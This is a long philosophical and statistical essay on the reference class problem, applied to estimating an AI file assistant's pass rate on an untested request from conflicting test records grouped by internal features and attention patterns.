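Reichenbach argued that narrower classes lead to more correct predictions. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, so someone who always bets on it is right half the time. If the cases divide into two equal groups, and the event happens in a quarter of one and three quarters of the other, someone who bets against it in the first group and on it in the second will be right 75% of the time.

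The testers could do the same with class A. They would have been right 950 times if they had predicted a pass on all 1,000 tested requests, and 960 times if they had predicted a failure on the 50 requests in A and a pass on the rest.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, makes a similar argument about probabilities. He considers forecasters who give the same probability to any two cases they can't tell apart. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If a share *u* of a class passes and the forecaster gives every member the probability *r*, the average error is

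u(1 − r)² + (1 − u)r² = u(1 − u) + (r − u)².

This is smallest when *r* equals *u*, so the best single forecast for a class is its own pass rate. A forecaster who can tell two subclasses apart therefore never does worse by using each one's own pass rate, and does better if the rates differ. Predicting 95% for every tested request gives an average squared error of 0.0475. Predicting 40% for the requests in class A and 97.9% for the others lowers it to 0.0316.

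Thorn proves this for all proper scoring rules, under which people expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The result doesn't hold if the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. In a class where 98% pass, forecasting 98% gives an average difference of 0.039, but forecasting 100% gives only 0.02. Thorn also assumes that forecasters predict the outcome for every member of a class or for members picked at random, but users don't pick their requests at random from the testers' classes.

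A bigger limitation for the testers is that Thorn assumes the true rate in each class is known, but they have only samples. Further splitting can never increase the error on the tested requests. If the testers put every request in its own class, that error would fall to zero, but they would have learned nothing about the next request. Splitting G off from the rest of F barely lowers the total squared error over F's 200 tested requests, from 3.920 to 3.918.

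### Five tests or two hundred?

An assistant with a true failure rate of 45% would pass five tests in a row about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, G's record of five passes in five tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. F's record of 4 failures in 200 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4.5%.

G's record doesn't distinguish it from F either. Five requests picked at random from F's 200 tested requests would all be passes 90% of the time.

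Whether F's record or G's own gives the better estimate for G depends on how much their true pass rates differ. If G's true pass rate is *g*, an estimate from five tests of G has an average squared error of g(1 − g)/5. An estimate of 98%, taken from F, has a squared error of (g − 0.98)², ignoring the small uncertainty in F's own rate. If *g* is 0.90, these errors are 0.018 and 0.0064, so the broader class gives the better estimate. It remains better for any true rate between about 80% and 99.8%.

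Henry Kyburg proposed comparing the ranges in which the two rates might lie. In an example from Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, we know that 25% of Californians have a university degree, but only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Kyburg would use 25% for a southern Californian. He would use the narrower class's rate only when the broader class's range doesn't fit inside the narrower one's. In the running example, F's pass rate is at least 95.5% and G's is at least 55%, so F's range fits inside G's and Kyburg would use F's pass rate.

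Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, objects that under Kyburg's approach a tiny change in the figures can completely change the prediction. For example, if the narrower class's rate is between 20% and 60% and the broader class's rate is 20%, the approach gives 20%. If the broader class's rate is 19% instead, the approach gives the range from 20% to 60%.

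The choice of confidence level can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant had passed only four of the five requests in G, and the testers calculated ranges with both lower and upper limits. At 95% confidence, F's range would be 95.0% to 99.45% and G's would be 28% to 99.49%. F's range would just fit inside G's, so the prediction would still come from F. At 90% confidence, F's range would end at 99.3% and G's at 99.0%. F's range would no longer fit, so the prediction would come from G instead, with a range of 34% to 99%.

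Wallmann also objects that Kyburg treats every value in a range alike. In an example he takes from an earlier critic, 51% of the balls a company orders for its urns are red, but in its Taiwan division the share is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from a Taiwanese urn and has to guess whether it's red or black. Under Kyburg's rule, the probability of red is 51%, since that figure lies within the division's range. But nearly all of the range is below 50%, so black is the better guess.

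This objection doesn't mean the testers should lower their estimate for G. Most of G's range lies below F's 98%, but the rate that best fits five passes out of five is 100%. An evaluator who keeps only the range loses that best-fitting rate.

### Using both records

The broader class's record can also inform an estimate for the narrower one. Thorn illustrates his version of this approach with a company of 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Its command unit has ten members, and either 20% or 30% of them are NCOs. Thorn counts all the possible groups of ten soldiers from the company that include either two or three NCOs. About 51.5% of these groups have two and 48.5% have three. Averaging 20% and 30% with these weights gives 24.85%, which is his probability that a particular member of the unit is an NCO.

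Wallmann shows that this method can give strange results. If the two possible shares are 20% and 40%, the answer is 26.6%. If they are 20% and 60%, the answer drops to 21.6%, even though the higher share has gone up. This happens because most groups of ten have roughly the same share of NCOs as the whole company, so the method gives very little weight to a share of 60%.

But people usually pick a reference class because they expect its members to differ from everyone else. Wallmann notes that smoking rates in the United States vary far more by age, education and poverty than they would among random groups of Americans. He therefore recommends starting from how much rates vary among the subclasses people actually use, which he calls the natural distribution, and updating on the narrower class's own record by Bayes' rule.

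For example, suppose the assistant has a pass rate of 100% in 95% of the graph-based classes inside F, and 60% in the other 5%. The average is 98%, the same as F's. The assistant would pass five out of five tests 7.8% of the time in a class with a 60% pass rate, and every time in a class with a 100% pass rate. After five passes, the probability that G is one of the worse classes falls from 5% to 0.4%, and the predicted pass rate rises to 99.8%. If the assistant had passed only three of the five, G would have to be one of the worse classes and the prediction would be 60%.

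Statisticians often use a simpler method called shrinkage, which treats the broader class's rate as a number of additional tests. If the testers count F's rate as 20 tests, it adds 19.6 passes to G's five real ones, giving 24.6 out of 25, or 98.4%. Strictly, they should first remove G's five requests from F, which lowers F's rate to 97.9%, but the answer is still 98.4%. The estimate changes gradually with G's results, to 94.4% if G had passed four of its five tests and 90.4% if it had passed three.

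In the usual version of this method, using a weight of 20 means assuming that pass rates in classes like G typically differ from 98% by about three percentage points. The choice of weight has little effect on the estimate from the actual record, since a weight of 2 gives 99.4% and a weight of 200 gives 98.0%. But if the assistant had passed only three of the five requests, the same weights would give 71% and 97%.

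Wallmann leaves determining the natural distribution to future research. The testers could divide F into many small graph-based classes and check whether F's four failures fall into the same one. If they do, pass rates probably vary a lot between classes, and G's own record deserves more weight. But four failures are too few to estimate the variation well.

All of these estimates are meant to be accurate over many predictions. Wallmann contrasts this with the approach of Jon Williamson, who prefers to minimise the worst expected loss and chooses the value in a class's range that is closest to 50%. From G's record alone, that would be 55%. This approach avoids extreme probabilities, but it isn't cautious about failures. If a class's pass rate is somewhere between 10% and 40%, Williamson would choose 40%, the highest value in the range.

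### When features and attention disagree

The methods for nested classes don't settle the conflict between F and A. For overlapping classes, Reichenbach advised in his 1949 book using the class of cases that belong to both. Fetzer (1977) quotes the passage in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*. For the file assistant, that class includes requests such as renaming jobs with long attachments, which the testers haven't tried. According to Thorn, Reichenbach thought that no inference was possible in that situation until someone had collected data on the overlap.

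The rule doesn't allow falling back on the base rate of 95%. F and A are both narrower than the set of all tested requests and have different pass rates from it, so either one defeats the base rate. In Thorn's wording of the principle, a narrower class does this even if another class has defeated that narrower class.

Class G doesn't break the tie either, because it also only overlaps with A. G would break the tie if the assistant passed on every request in it, tested or untested, since the assistant would then pass on the new request whatever its attention pattern. But five passes can't show that the assistant passes on every request in G.

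The two pass rates don't limit how often the assistant might fail in the overlap. They would if the overlap were a large part of F. For example, if it made up a tenth of F and F's overall failure rate were 2%, the assistant could fail on at most a fifth of the requests in the overlap. But none of F's 200 tested requests was also in A, which suggests at 95% confidence that the overlap is less than 1.5% of F. Failing on all of it would lower F's overall pass rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and the testers can't rule out a drop that small.

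Thorn discusses an example that shows why Reichenbach's caution makes sense. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9/11 of the creatures that are either birds or sea tortoises can fly. Herman is a sea tortoise. If nobody has statistics on whether sea tortoises can fly, "birds or sea tortoises" might be the narrowest class with a record, but it would be absurd to conclude that Herman can probably fly, because that record comes entirely from birds.

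Class F is a more natural class, but its record contains no requests with the new request's attention pattern, and class A's record contains none with the new request's features. As Thorn explains it, direct inference assumes that the individual is as likely to have the property as a randomly chosen member of the class. That assumption may well be false for the new request, whichever class is used.

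However, a difference from the tested cases isn't enough to block the inference, because every new request differs from them somehow. None of the tested requests had the user's exact wording, for example. The difference in attention pattern matters because the assistant passed on only 40% of requests that shared the new request's pattern, compared with 98% of the others.

Suspending judgment also has a drawback, because the company has to either let the assistant carry out the request or stop it, and both choices carry a risk. Reichenbach himself thought people need probabilities because they have to act, and he compared anyone facing an uncertain future to a gambler. His advice works well if the request can wait while the testers try some renaming jobs with long attachments. Otherwise, the company needs some kind of estimate. Kyburg and his co-author Choh Man Teng would accept the whole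 range from 40% to 98%, while Thorn has a formula that combines the two pass rates into one.

### How narrow is narrow enough?

Reichenbach's examples use existing categories, such as age and disease. Similarity scores don't divide requests into ready-made categories, so the testers can set the threshold for a class anywhere. Suppose class F used a feature-similarity threshold of 0.5, and the testers now try higher ones.

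| Feature similarity of at least | Tested | Passed | Pass rate | Lowest pass rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0 | – | – | – |

The prediction falls from 98% to 67% as the threshold for reliable statistics rises. Three tests are clearly too few, but the rule doesn't settle whether 12 or 60 are enough. Reichenbach wrote about balancing the importance of a prediction against the reliability available, which leaves the choice of threshold to the evaluator.

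If the testers keep raising the threshold and adding other descriptions, the class eventually contains only the new request. As Thorn notes, a class with one member always has a rate of 0 or 1. If the assistant always chooses the highest-scoring token and nothing else varies between runs, it will either pass the request every time or fail it every time. The rate in the narrowest class therefore predicts the result perfectly, but the testers can learn that rate only by running the request to the end.

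If the assistant samples its tokens at random, the request can have a pass rate of its own, such as 49 passes in every 50 runs. But if the testers narrowed the class further by specifying the random numbers used for sampling, the rate would again be 0 or 1. Reichenbach discussed a similar question about nature. Under classical physics, repeatedly narrowing the class would bring an event's probability ever closer to 0 or 1, whereas quantum mechanics sets a limit short of certainty. He thought this difference mattered little in practice because people have to stop narrowing long before they reach such a limit.

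Fetzer argues that such narrow classes also make it impossible to tell which properties matter. He describes a misty morning when his 1970 Audi, with 88,358.4 miles on it, wouldn't start. He was wearing a flannel overshirt and had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour earlier. With enough details like these, the description fits only that one attempt. Damp in the distributor may have mattered and the overshirt presumably didn't, but Reichenbach's test of relevance can't show this from a single attempt, because it compares the rate of an outcome among cases with a property to the rate in the wider class. An evaluator who describes a request by all its features and attention weights will have the same problem.

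### Classes that fit the answer

An evaluator can also make a class narrower by choosing its members for their outcomes. Thorn's example concerns Flint, his neighbour's dachshund. A class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but this is no evidence about how long Flint will live. The testers could similarly narrow A to the new request and the 30 failures and predict a failure, or to the new request and the 20 passes and predict a pass.

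Most people would notice that such a class is meaningless, but an evaluator can create a less obvious one by accident. Suppose the new request has 300 active features, and each is also active on ten of the 50 requests in A. Even if a feature has nothing to do with passing, there is about a 0.3% chance that the assistant failed on all ten requests where it is active. If the features are independent, there is a 58% chance that this happens for at least one of the 300. If it does, an evaluator who searched for the most striking feature would have a meaningless class that is narrower than A, has a recognisable property and has a pass rate of 0%.

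Kyburg and others tried to exclude such classes by allowing only "projectable" properties, those that support generalisations from known cases to new ones. Thorn objects that they didn't say how to recognise these properties.

So something besides narrowness has to set the threshold. The testers could choose the threshold that best predicts outcomes they already know. For each of the 1,000 tested requests, they would hide the outcome, form a class from the other 999 at each threshold, and use that class's pass rate as the prediction. They would then choose the threshold with the smallest average squared error. A very high threshold would predict badly because classes of two or three requests give erratic pass rates, and a very low one because it lumps different kinds of request together. The testers should then check their choice on fresh requests, because the best of many thresholds may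 have scored well by luck.

This would give them a defensible threshold for requests like those they have tested. They still wouldn't know how the assistant handles renaming jobs with long attachments, because they have no outcomes to hide for those requests. To go further, they would need to know which differences between requests affect whether the assistant passes. They could then stop narrowing the class once none of the remaining differences mattered.

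## Should the class be chosen by relevance instead of narrowness?

Under Reichenbach's rule, an evaluator keeps narrowing the class for as long as the statistics stay reliable. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, instead recommended the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no relevant division splits it into parts with different rates of that outcome. Salmon proposed the rule for his theory of scientific explanation, but it works the same way for predictions.

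A property C is relevant to an outcome T within a class R if

P(T | R and C) ≠ P(T | R).

A property is relevant if members of R that have it show the outcome at a different rate from R as a whole. Salmon's example is whether John Smith will live another ten years. His age, occupation and health are relevant. But if he is a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, it makes no difference whether he has blue eyes or an even licence plate number. Reichenbach let people ignore irrelevant properties when dividing a class, but Salmon's rule forbids dividing by them, because doing so excludes evidence about other steeplejacks for no gain.

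If the class is chosen by relevance, the testers should stay with class F (matching features) and its 200 tests, because the five passes in class G (matching attribution graphs) don't distinguish G from the rest of F. The testers also no longer have to narrow the class towards the single new request just because each request is unique.

Salmon also counts only divisions that someone could make without knowing the outcomes. This rule excludes a class made up of the new request and the 30 failures in class A (matching attention patterns).

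### Can a class with mixed results be homogeneous?

Salmon thought that some classes with mixed results really are homogeneous. In a radioactive sample, for example, a certain share of atoms will decay within an hour, but nothing about the atoms separates those that will from those that won't. *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (Salmon, 1974) recounts Coffa's objection that a class is homogeneous only if all its members have the outcome or none do.

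Coffa's objection is strong for an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring token, because a detailed enough description would then separate the passes from the failures in any mixed class. Salmon's rule, applied strictly, would therefore give the new request a probability of 0 or 1, as would endless narrowing.

In practice, Salmon let people stop dividing a class earlier. He called a class epistemically homogeneous if we suspect that a relevant division exists but don't know what it is. For example, some streptococcus infections respond to penicillin and others don't, and doctors may not know why. He called a class practically homogeneous if we know what would divide it but can't feasibly sort its members, as with the exact force and angle of each coin toss. Both kinds depend on limits on what we know or can do, and Salmon insisted in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* that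 homogeneity itself requires more.

Class F can be homogeneous only in these weaker senses. The testers stop dividing it when they know of no more relevant differences, and a new discovery could make them start dividing again. That seems reasonable, but it means the rule's answer depends on which divisions they have been able to test.

### Features first or attention first?

The testers haven't been able to test the division that matters most. To find out whether F is homogeneous with respect to attention pattern, they would have to compare the requests in F that have the new request's pattern with those that don't, but none of the 200 tested requests in F has that pattern. For the same reason, they can't check whether A is homogeneous with respect to features.

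As a result, the prediction can depend on which division the testers make first. Suppose they first divide all 1,000 requests by features. The pass rate is 98% in F and 94% outside it, so the division looks relevant and they put the new request in F. They can't divide F by attention pattern, so they predict 98%. If they first divide the 1,000 by attention pattern instead, the pass rate is 40% in A and 98% outside it. They put the new request in A, can't divide A by features, and predict 40%.

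Taken literally, the rule favours F, because F seems to be about four times as large as A. But Salmon preferred a broad class because it provides more evidence about a rate. More tests of F make its 98% estimate more precise, but they don't make it a better guide to requests with a different attention pattern.

Salmon admitted that his rule could leave a genuine ambiguity. He imagined drawing from an urn where red comes up on a quarter of prime-numbered draws and three quarters of even-numbered ones. Both classes may be homogeneous. The second draw belongs to both, and since 2 is the only even prime, no other draw can show what happens when the classes overlap. The testers can examine their overlap further by writing more renaming requests with long attachments.

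The testers can also check why features seemed relevant. F's pass rate is higher than that of the other requests only because the others include all 50 tested members of A. Without A, the assistant passed on 734 of the remaining 750 requests outside F, or 97.9%, which is practically the same as F's 98%. But attention pattern still makes a big difference without F, with a pass rate of 40% in A and 97.9% among the rest.

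So relevance, unlike narrowness, gives the testers a reason to prefer A's record. The reason is limited, though, because they have learned that features make little difference when the troublesome attention pattern is absent, and the new request has that pattern.

### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

Judging relevance from samples is harder than Salmon's definition suggests, because two groups of tests will almost never have exactly the same pass rate, and someone has to decide whether the difference is real or due to chance. Cheng (2009) argued in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that statisticians already have methods for this, because choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model.

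Cheng, a law professor, was writing about court cases. In one of his examples, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant compares her with other smokers. Each side picks a plausible class that helps its case, and the jury has no obvious way to choose between the two classes.

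Cheng compares choosing a class to drawing a curve through data on students' study hours and grades. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve will follow every accident and predict the next students' grades badly, which statisticians call overfitting. In Cheng's view, a class that is too narrow is an overfitted model, and one that is too broad leaves out useful information.

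Statisticians use formulas to balance fit against complexity. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, a reply to Cheng, notes that Cheng recommends the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or something similar. Its formula is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the probability it gives to the results that actually occurred. Lower scores are better. An extra quantity is worth estimating only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

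The testers can use this to compare ways of dividing their 1,000 requests. If they use both descriptions, they have three groups (F, A and the rest), each with its own pass rate, and they need a further assumption to predict the result for a request in both F and A.

| Requests divided by | Quantities estimated | AIC | Prediction for the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 399.0 | 95% |
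| Features | 2 | 395.3 | 98% |
| Attention pattern | 2 | 265.3 | 40% |
| Both | 3 | 267.3 | 42%, if their effects are independent |

Attention pattern scores much better than features. Adding features to it hardly improves the fit and makes the score slightly worse. If one side in a dispute proposed class F and the other class A, Cheng's method would favour A.

The method gives a less clear answer on how similar two requests must be to belong to the same class. Raising F's threshold for feature similarity from 0.5 to 0.6 would split its tested requests into 60 with a pass rate of 95% and 140 with a pass rate of 99%. AIC is lower, and therefore better, with the two groups separated (39.7) than with F kept whole (41.2), so the prediction from features would be 95%. The Bayesian information criterion, another common formula, has a larger penalty for each extra quantity. It is lower with F kept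 whole (44.5) than with the groups separated (46.3), so the prediction would stay at 98%. Dividing F by attribution graph gives a worse score than keeping it whole under both formulas.

Franklin thinks AIC is respectable, but he describes smoothing as an alternative. Smoothing predicts from a weighted average of nearby cases, with more weight for closer ones, so it doesn't need a cut-off. For example, the testers could double a request's weight for each 0.1 of feature similarity above 0.5, which would give a pass rate of about 96%. They would still have to decide how fast the weights should rise, and how to weigh closeness in features against closeness in attention pattern.

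Cheng claimed to have solved the problem only for the courts. He conceded that nobody knows how to find the single best model of something, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. A developer and an outside auditor could argue over F and A in the same way. But the better of two classes can still be bad, and a company deciding whether to give the assistant access to a user's files needs to know how reliable the prediction from that class is.

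### A prediction for requests nobody has tested

Franklin, a mathematician, defines a property as relevant if it's correlated with the outcome and isn't redundant given the other properties. For him, the right reference class is the set of cases that share every relevant property with the new one. If features and attention pattern are both relevant, the right class for the new request is the overlap of F and A.

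Franklin also considers what to do if that class is empty, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and we know nothing about Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this case unsolved. If the two rates were close, it wouldn't matter much which one we used, but when they conflict, he thinks any way of combining them is unreliable.

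Statistical software will still produce a number. Logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible results, works with odds, meaning passes divided by failures. The odds of passing are 734/16, or 45.9, for requests in neither class. They are 196/4, or 49, in F and 20/30, or 0.67, in A. So being in F multiplies the odds by 49/45.9, or 1.07, and being in A multiplies them by 0.67/45.9, or 0.0145. If both effects apply in full to the new request, its odds are

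45.9 × 1.07 × 0.0145 = 0.71,

which is a pass rate of 0.71/1.71, or 42%. Sampling error alone gives this prediction a 95% range of roughly 17% to 71%.

The calculation assumes that features have the same effect on the odds whatever the attention pattern is. The statistical model above therefore has no interaction term, which would multiply the odds by a further factor for requests in both classes.

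The interaction could plausibly go in either direction. Renaming a folder may be simple enough that the assistant doesn't need to pay much attention to the user's instructions, so a long attachment would do less harm than usual. Or the attachment may be full of file names that the assistant confuses with the files in the folder, which would make things worse. The interaction would have to multiply the odds by about 69 to raise the prediction to F's 98%, or divide them by about 6 to lower it to 10%. The model fits the 1,000 tests equally well with either value, because none of those tests is in both classes. Any selection formula would also give both versions the same score, since they have the same fit and the same number of quantities.

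The assumption also depends on the scale. Instead of multiplying odds, the testers could add differences in pass rates, which would give 40%, or multiply failure rates, which would give a pass rate of 44%. The answers are close only because F's pass rate is similar to that of the requests in neither class. In all three calculations, the estimate depends almost entirely on A's record.

Franklin notes that two properties can be relevant together even if neither is relevant alone, and he hopes such cases are rare. This example could be one of them. The features look irrelevant outside A, but the testers can't rule out that they matter a great deal inside it.

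### Does a relevant internal property stay relevant?

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the structure of an attribution graph can reveal mistakes in a model's reasoning. Its results suggest that evaluators shouldn't count on internal properties having the same effect everywhere.

They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work step by step through Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions, and school maths word problems from GSM8K. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with more interpretable substitutes and made an attribution graph for each step. They then pruned each graph and summarised it with statistics such as how many features it had, how active they were, how much they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these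 statistics whether the step was correct.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 76% | 70% | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 62% | 92% | 57% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 55% | 70% |
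| All three | 65% | 91% | 71% |

Within each domain, the graph statistics did better than every other method the researchers tried, including the model's own confidence and probes on its activations. On arithmetic, the best of the other methods scored 76%.

The classifiers performed poorly in other domains. The one that scored 92% on arithmetic scored only 57% on school maths problems, although those involve arithmetic too. Two of the cross-domain scores were slightly below 50%, so in those cases the graphs the classifier rated most likely to come from incorrect steps were, if anything, slightly more likely to come from correct ones.

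This fits Salmon's definition, under which a property is relevant within a particular class. A dense graph may signal trouble in one domain but not in another. In the logistic model, that would be an interaction between structure and domain, which the 42% prediction assumes is absent.

However, the study doesn't show that relevance itself changed in every case. Graphs from one domain might be larger than those from another. A classifier trained on the smaller graphs to flag any above a certain size as errors would then flag nearly all the graphs from the other domain, even if larger graphs were a sign of error in both. The evidence also comes from one small model, and only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong. Finally, the classifier classified the step whose graph it was given, whereas the file assistant's testers want to predict behaviour many steps later.

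Training on all three domains together recovered most of the loss, although the Boolean score stayed well below the Boolean specialist's. The combined classifier had examples of errors from each domain, so it could learn how the signs of error differed. The testers could do the same with attention and features if they had some results from the overlap.

Even within one domain, some parts of a graph are more relevant than others. On arithmetic, removing the statistics on features' activity and influence cut the score from 92.5% to 88.3%, while removing those on the graph's connections cut it only to 90.9%. An evaluator who matched graphs on their connections alone might therefore leave out the more useful information.

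The classifier would also be poor at detecting wrong steps, because to catch 95% of them it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps on arithmetic and about 80% in the other two domains. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the school maths steps by their graph statistics, the wrong steps lay within the region occupied by correct ones, but part of that region contained only correct steps. A graph in that part is better evidence of a correct step than a graph where the two overlap, even one that closely resembles the graphs of many correct steps.

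The researchers also found some evidence that the differences help cause the errors. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied before finishing the sum in brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched that feature off, the model did the steps in the right order. This was a single case, though they also corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

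### What if every probability already names a class?

Some philosophers would question whether the new request has a single pass rate for the testers to find. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that probability is a relation between two things, so the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually do the reverse and define conditional probabilities from unconditional ones.

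Hájek separates two versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical one is about which of the competing figures is the true probability. He thinks this isn't a real problem, because every probability is relative to a reference class. F's 98% and A's 40% can both be correct, each for its own class, like the figures of Reichenbach's two doctors.

The epistemological version is about which figure should guide what we believe and do, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains. The company still has to decide whether to let the assistant rename the folder, and being told that both figures are correct doesn't help it decide.

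An evaluator who accepts Hájek's view can still state the conditions. Instead of "The assistant has a 98% chance of passing", which leaves the condition out, the evaluator can write "The assistant passed 98% of tested requests with these features, none of which had this attention pattern." This is true and shows that the new request differs from the tested ones in a way that may matter. The evaluator can word A's record in the same way and add that no tests cover the two conditions together, so the figure the company most needs is missing.

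The evaluator can also work out what the missing figure would have to be for the company to change its mind. Suppose the company lets the assistant go ahead only if it has at least a 90% chance of passing. The logistic model predicts 42%, so the interaction between features and attention would have to multiply the odds of passing by about 13. The testers can then ask whether they have any reason to expect such a large effect from a simple renaming job.

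## Can conflicting pass rates be combined into one prediction?

Reichenbach would make no prediction from class F (matching features) and class A (matching attention patterns) until someone had tested requests that belong to both, but the company may have to decide sooner. Several philosophers and computer scientists disagree with him and have proposed ways to combine conflicting pass rates, but their methods give very different answers. From F's 98% and A's 40%, one formula gives 97% and another gives 63%.

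### What two pass rates leave open

The methods can disagree this much because the two pass rates don't determine the pass rate among inputs that belong to both classes. The philosopher John Pollock notes in *Probable Probabilities* (2007) that if the rates in two overlapping classes are both strictly between 0 and 1, the rate in their intersection can be anything from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose an assistant has two mechanisms for handling files. One saves disk space by creating a shortcut to a file instead of a copy. The other avoids duplicates by deleting the original once the copy exists. Each is harmless alone, but when both are active, the assistant creates a shortcut to a file and then deletes the file. Suppose 1,000 requests activate the first mechanism and 1,000 activate the second, with ten requests in both groups. If the assistant fails only those ten, its pass rate is 99% in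 each group and 0% on the requests they share.

The pass rates for F and A allow just as wide a range of pass rates on their overlap, which is probably so small that the assistant could pass or fail all of it without changing either figure.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would carry over to the overlap, but no finite number of tests can establish one.

Any method of combining the rates therefore needs a further assumption about the overlap. Pollock thinks we can't avoid such assumptions and that some are reasonable. He gives the example of Bernard, who tests positive for a rare disease on two unrelated tests. There may be no studies of patients who test positive on both, but Bernard seems clearly more likely to have the disease than someone with only one positive result.

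### A range or an average

Kyburg and Teng would give the smallest range that includes both rates, which is 40% to 98% for the new request. If the testers also allow for sampling error in each record, the range widens to roughly 26% to 99%.

Kyburg's earlier system was even more cautious. Ronald Loui (1986) explains in *Computing Reference Classes* that it didn't settle a conflict between ranges such as 10–60% and 40–80% by merging them or by keeping their overlap. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) give the example of Fred, a heavy smoker with high cholesterol. If 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, Kyburg's system puts Fred's risk somewhere between 0% and 100%. Bacchus and colleagues object that Fred's doctor still has to make a decision, and that conflicting evidence is no reason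 to give up. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, also treat such conflicts as a problem for the system.

The overlap's pass rate may lie outside the range from 40% to 98%. In the example with the shortcuts, both classes have a pass rate of 99%, so the range shrinks to that single figure, even though the assistant fails every request in the overlap. The method is most precise when the two rates match, but matching rates don't show that the mechanisms work well together.

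If the company requires a 90% chance of passing, it also needs a rule for deciding what to do when the range includes both 40% and 98%, such as using the pass rate of the worst class.

Thorn once found this kind of range reasonable. For example, Flint the dachshund is both a small-breed dog and a boarhound. If 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, Thorn thought we could conclude that Flint's chance of living to twelve is between 40% and 60%. In his later paper, he calls this approach arguably ad hoc and offers a formula that gives exactly 50%.

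A simple average of F's and A's rates is 69%. That would be the right estimate if the overlap behaved either just like F or just like A and we thought the two equally likely. Weighting the rates by the number of tests gives 86%, but F then counts four times as much as A only because the testers wrote more requests about sorting files. Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, says such weighted votes aren't unreasonable, but nobody has shown mathematically that they estimate the overlap's rate accurately.

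An average also always lies between the two rates. It could never make Bernard's two positive tests add up to stronger evidence than one.

### Multiplying the odds

Thorn's formula and Pollock's both allow evidence to add up in this way. If *r* and *s* are the pass rates in the two classes, Thorn's prediction is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

For F and A, this is 0.392/(0.392 + 0.012), or 97%. Pollock's formula also uses the base rate *a*, which is 95% for the file assistant:

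rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

This is 0.0196/0.031, or 63%.

The difference is easier to see in the odds of passing, which are 49 in F, 2/3 in A and 19 over all tested requests (the base odds). Thorn's formula multiplies the odds of the two classes, which gives 49 × 2/3, or 32.7. Pollock's formula also divides this product by the base odds, which gives 32.7/19, or 1.72.

Dividing by the base odds changes how strong each rate is as evidence. The assistant passes most requests anyway, so F's 98% pass rate is only weak evidence for a pass. It raises the odds from 19 to 49, a factor of 2.6. A's 40% is strong evidence for a failure, because it lowers the odds from 19 to 2/3, a factor of 28.5. Pollock's formula starts from odds of 19 and applies both factors. Thorn's formula in effect starts from even odds, so it treats F's 98% as very strong evidence for a pass and A's 40% as weak evidence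 for a failure. If the base rate were 50%, the two formulas would agree.

The table shows how the methods handle some other pairs of rates, with the base rate kept at 95%.

| Pass rates in the two classes | Range | Average | Odds multiplied (Thorn's formula) | Odds multiplied, then divided by the base odds (Pollock's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 40% | 40–98% | 69% | 97% | 63% |
| 98% and 50% | 50–98% | 74% | 98% | 72% |
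| 90% and 90% | 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 81% |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Thorn defends his formula partly by its general properties. One, which he calls balance, is that a class with a pass rate of 50% never affects the prediction. He admits that someone might doubt this but finds it plausible because such a class favours neither outcome. But in the second row of the table, the assistant fails half the time in one class, which is ten times its overall failure rate, and Thorn's formula ignores that class.

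Another property, synergy, means that two rates above 50% combine into a rate higher than either. This seems right for two positive medical tests. But in the third row, the assistant fails twice as often in each class as it does overall. Each class is therefore a reason to expect more failures, yet the formula predicts a pass rate higher than that of either class.

Fred's case shows the same problem. Thorn's formula combines risks of 15% and 9% into a risk of 1.7%, because it counts any risk below 50% as evidence that Fred will stay healthy. If 5% of all people got heart disease, Pollock's formula would put Fred's risk at 25%, which seems far more sensible for a man with two risk factors.

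### Thorn's argument from pairs

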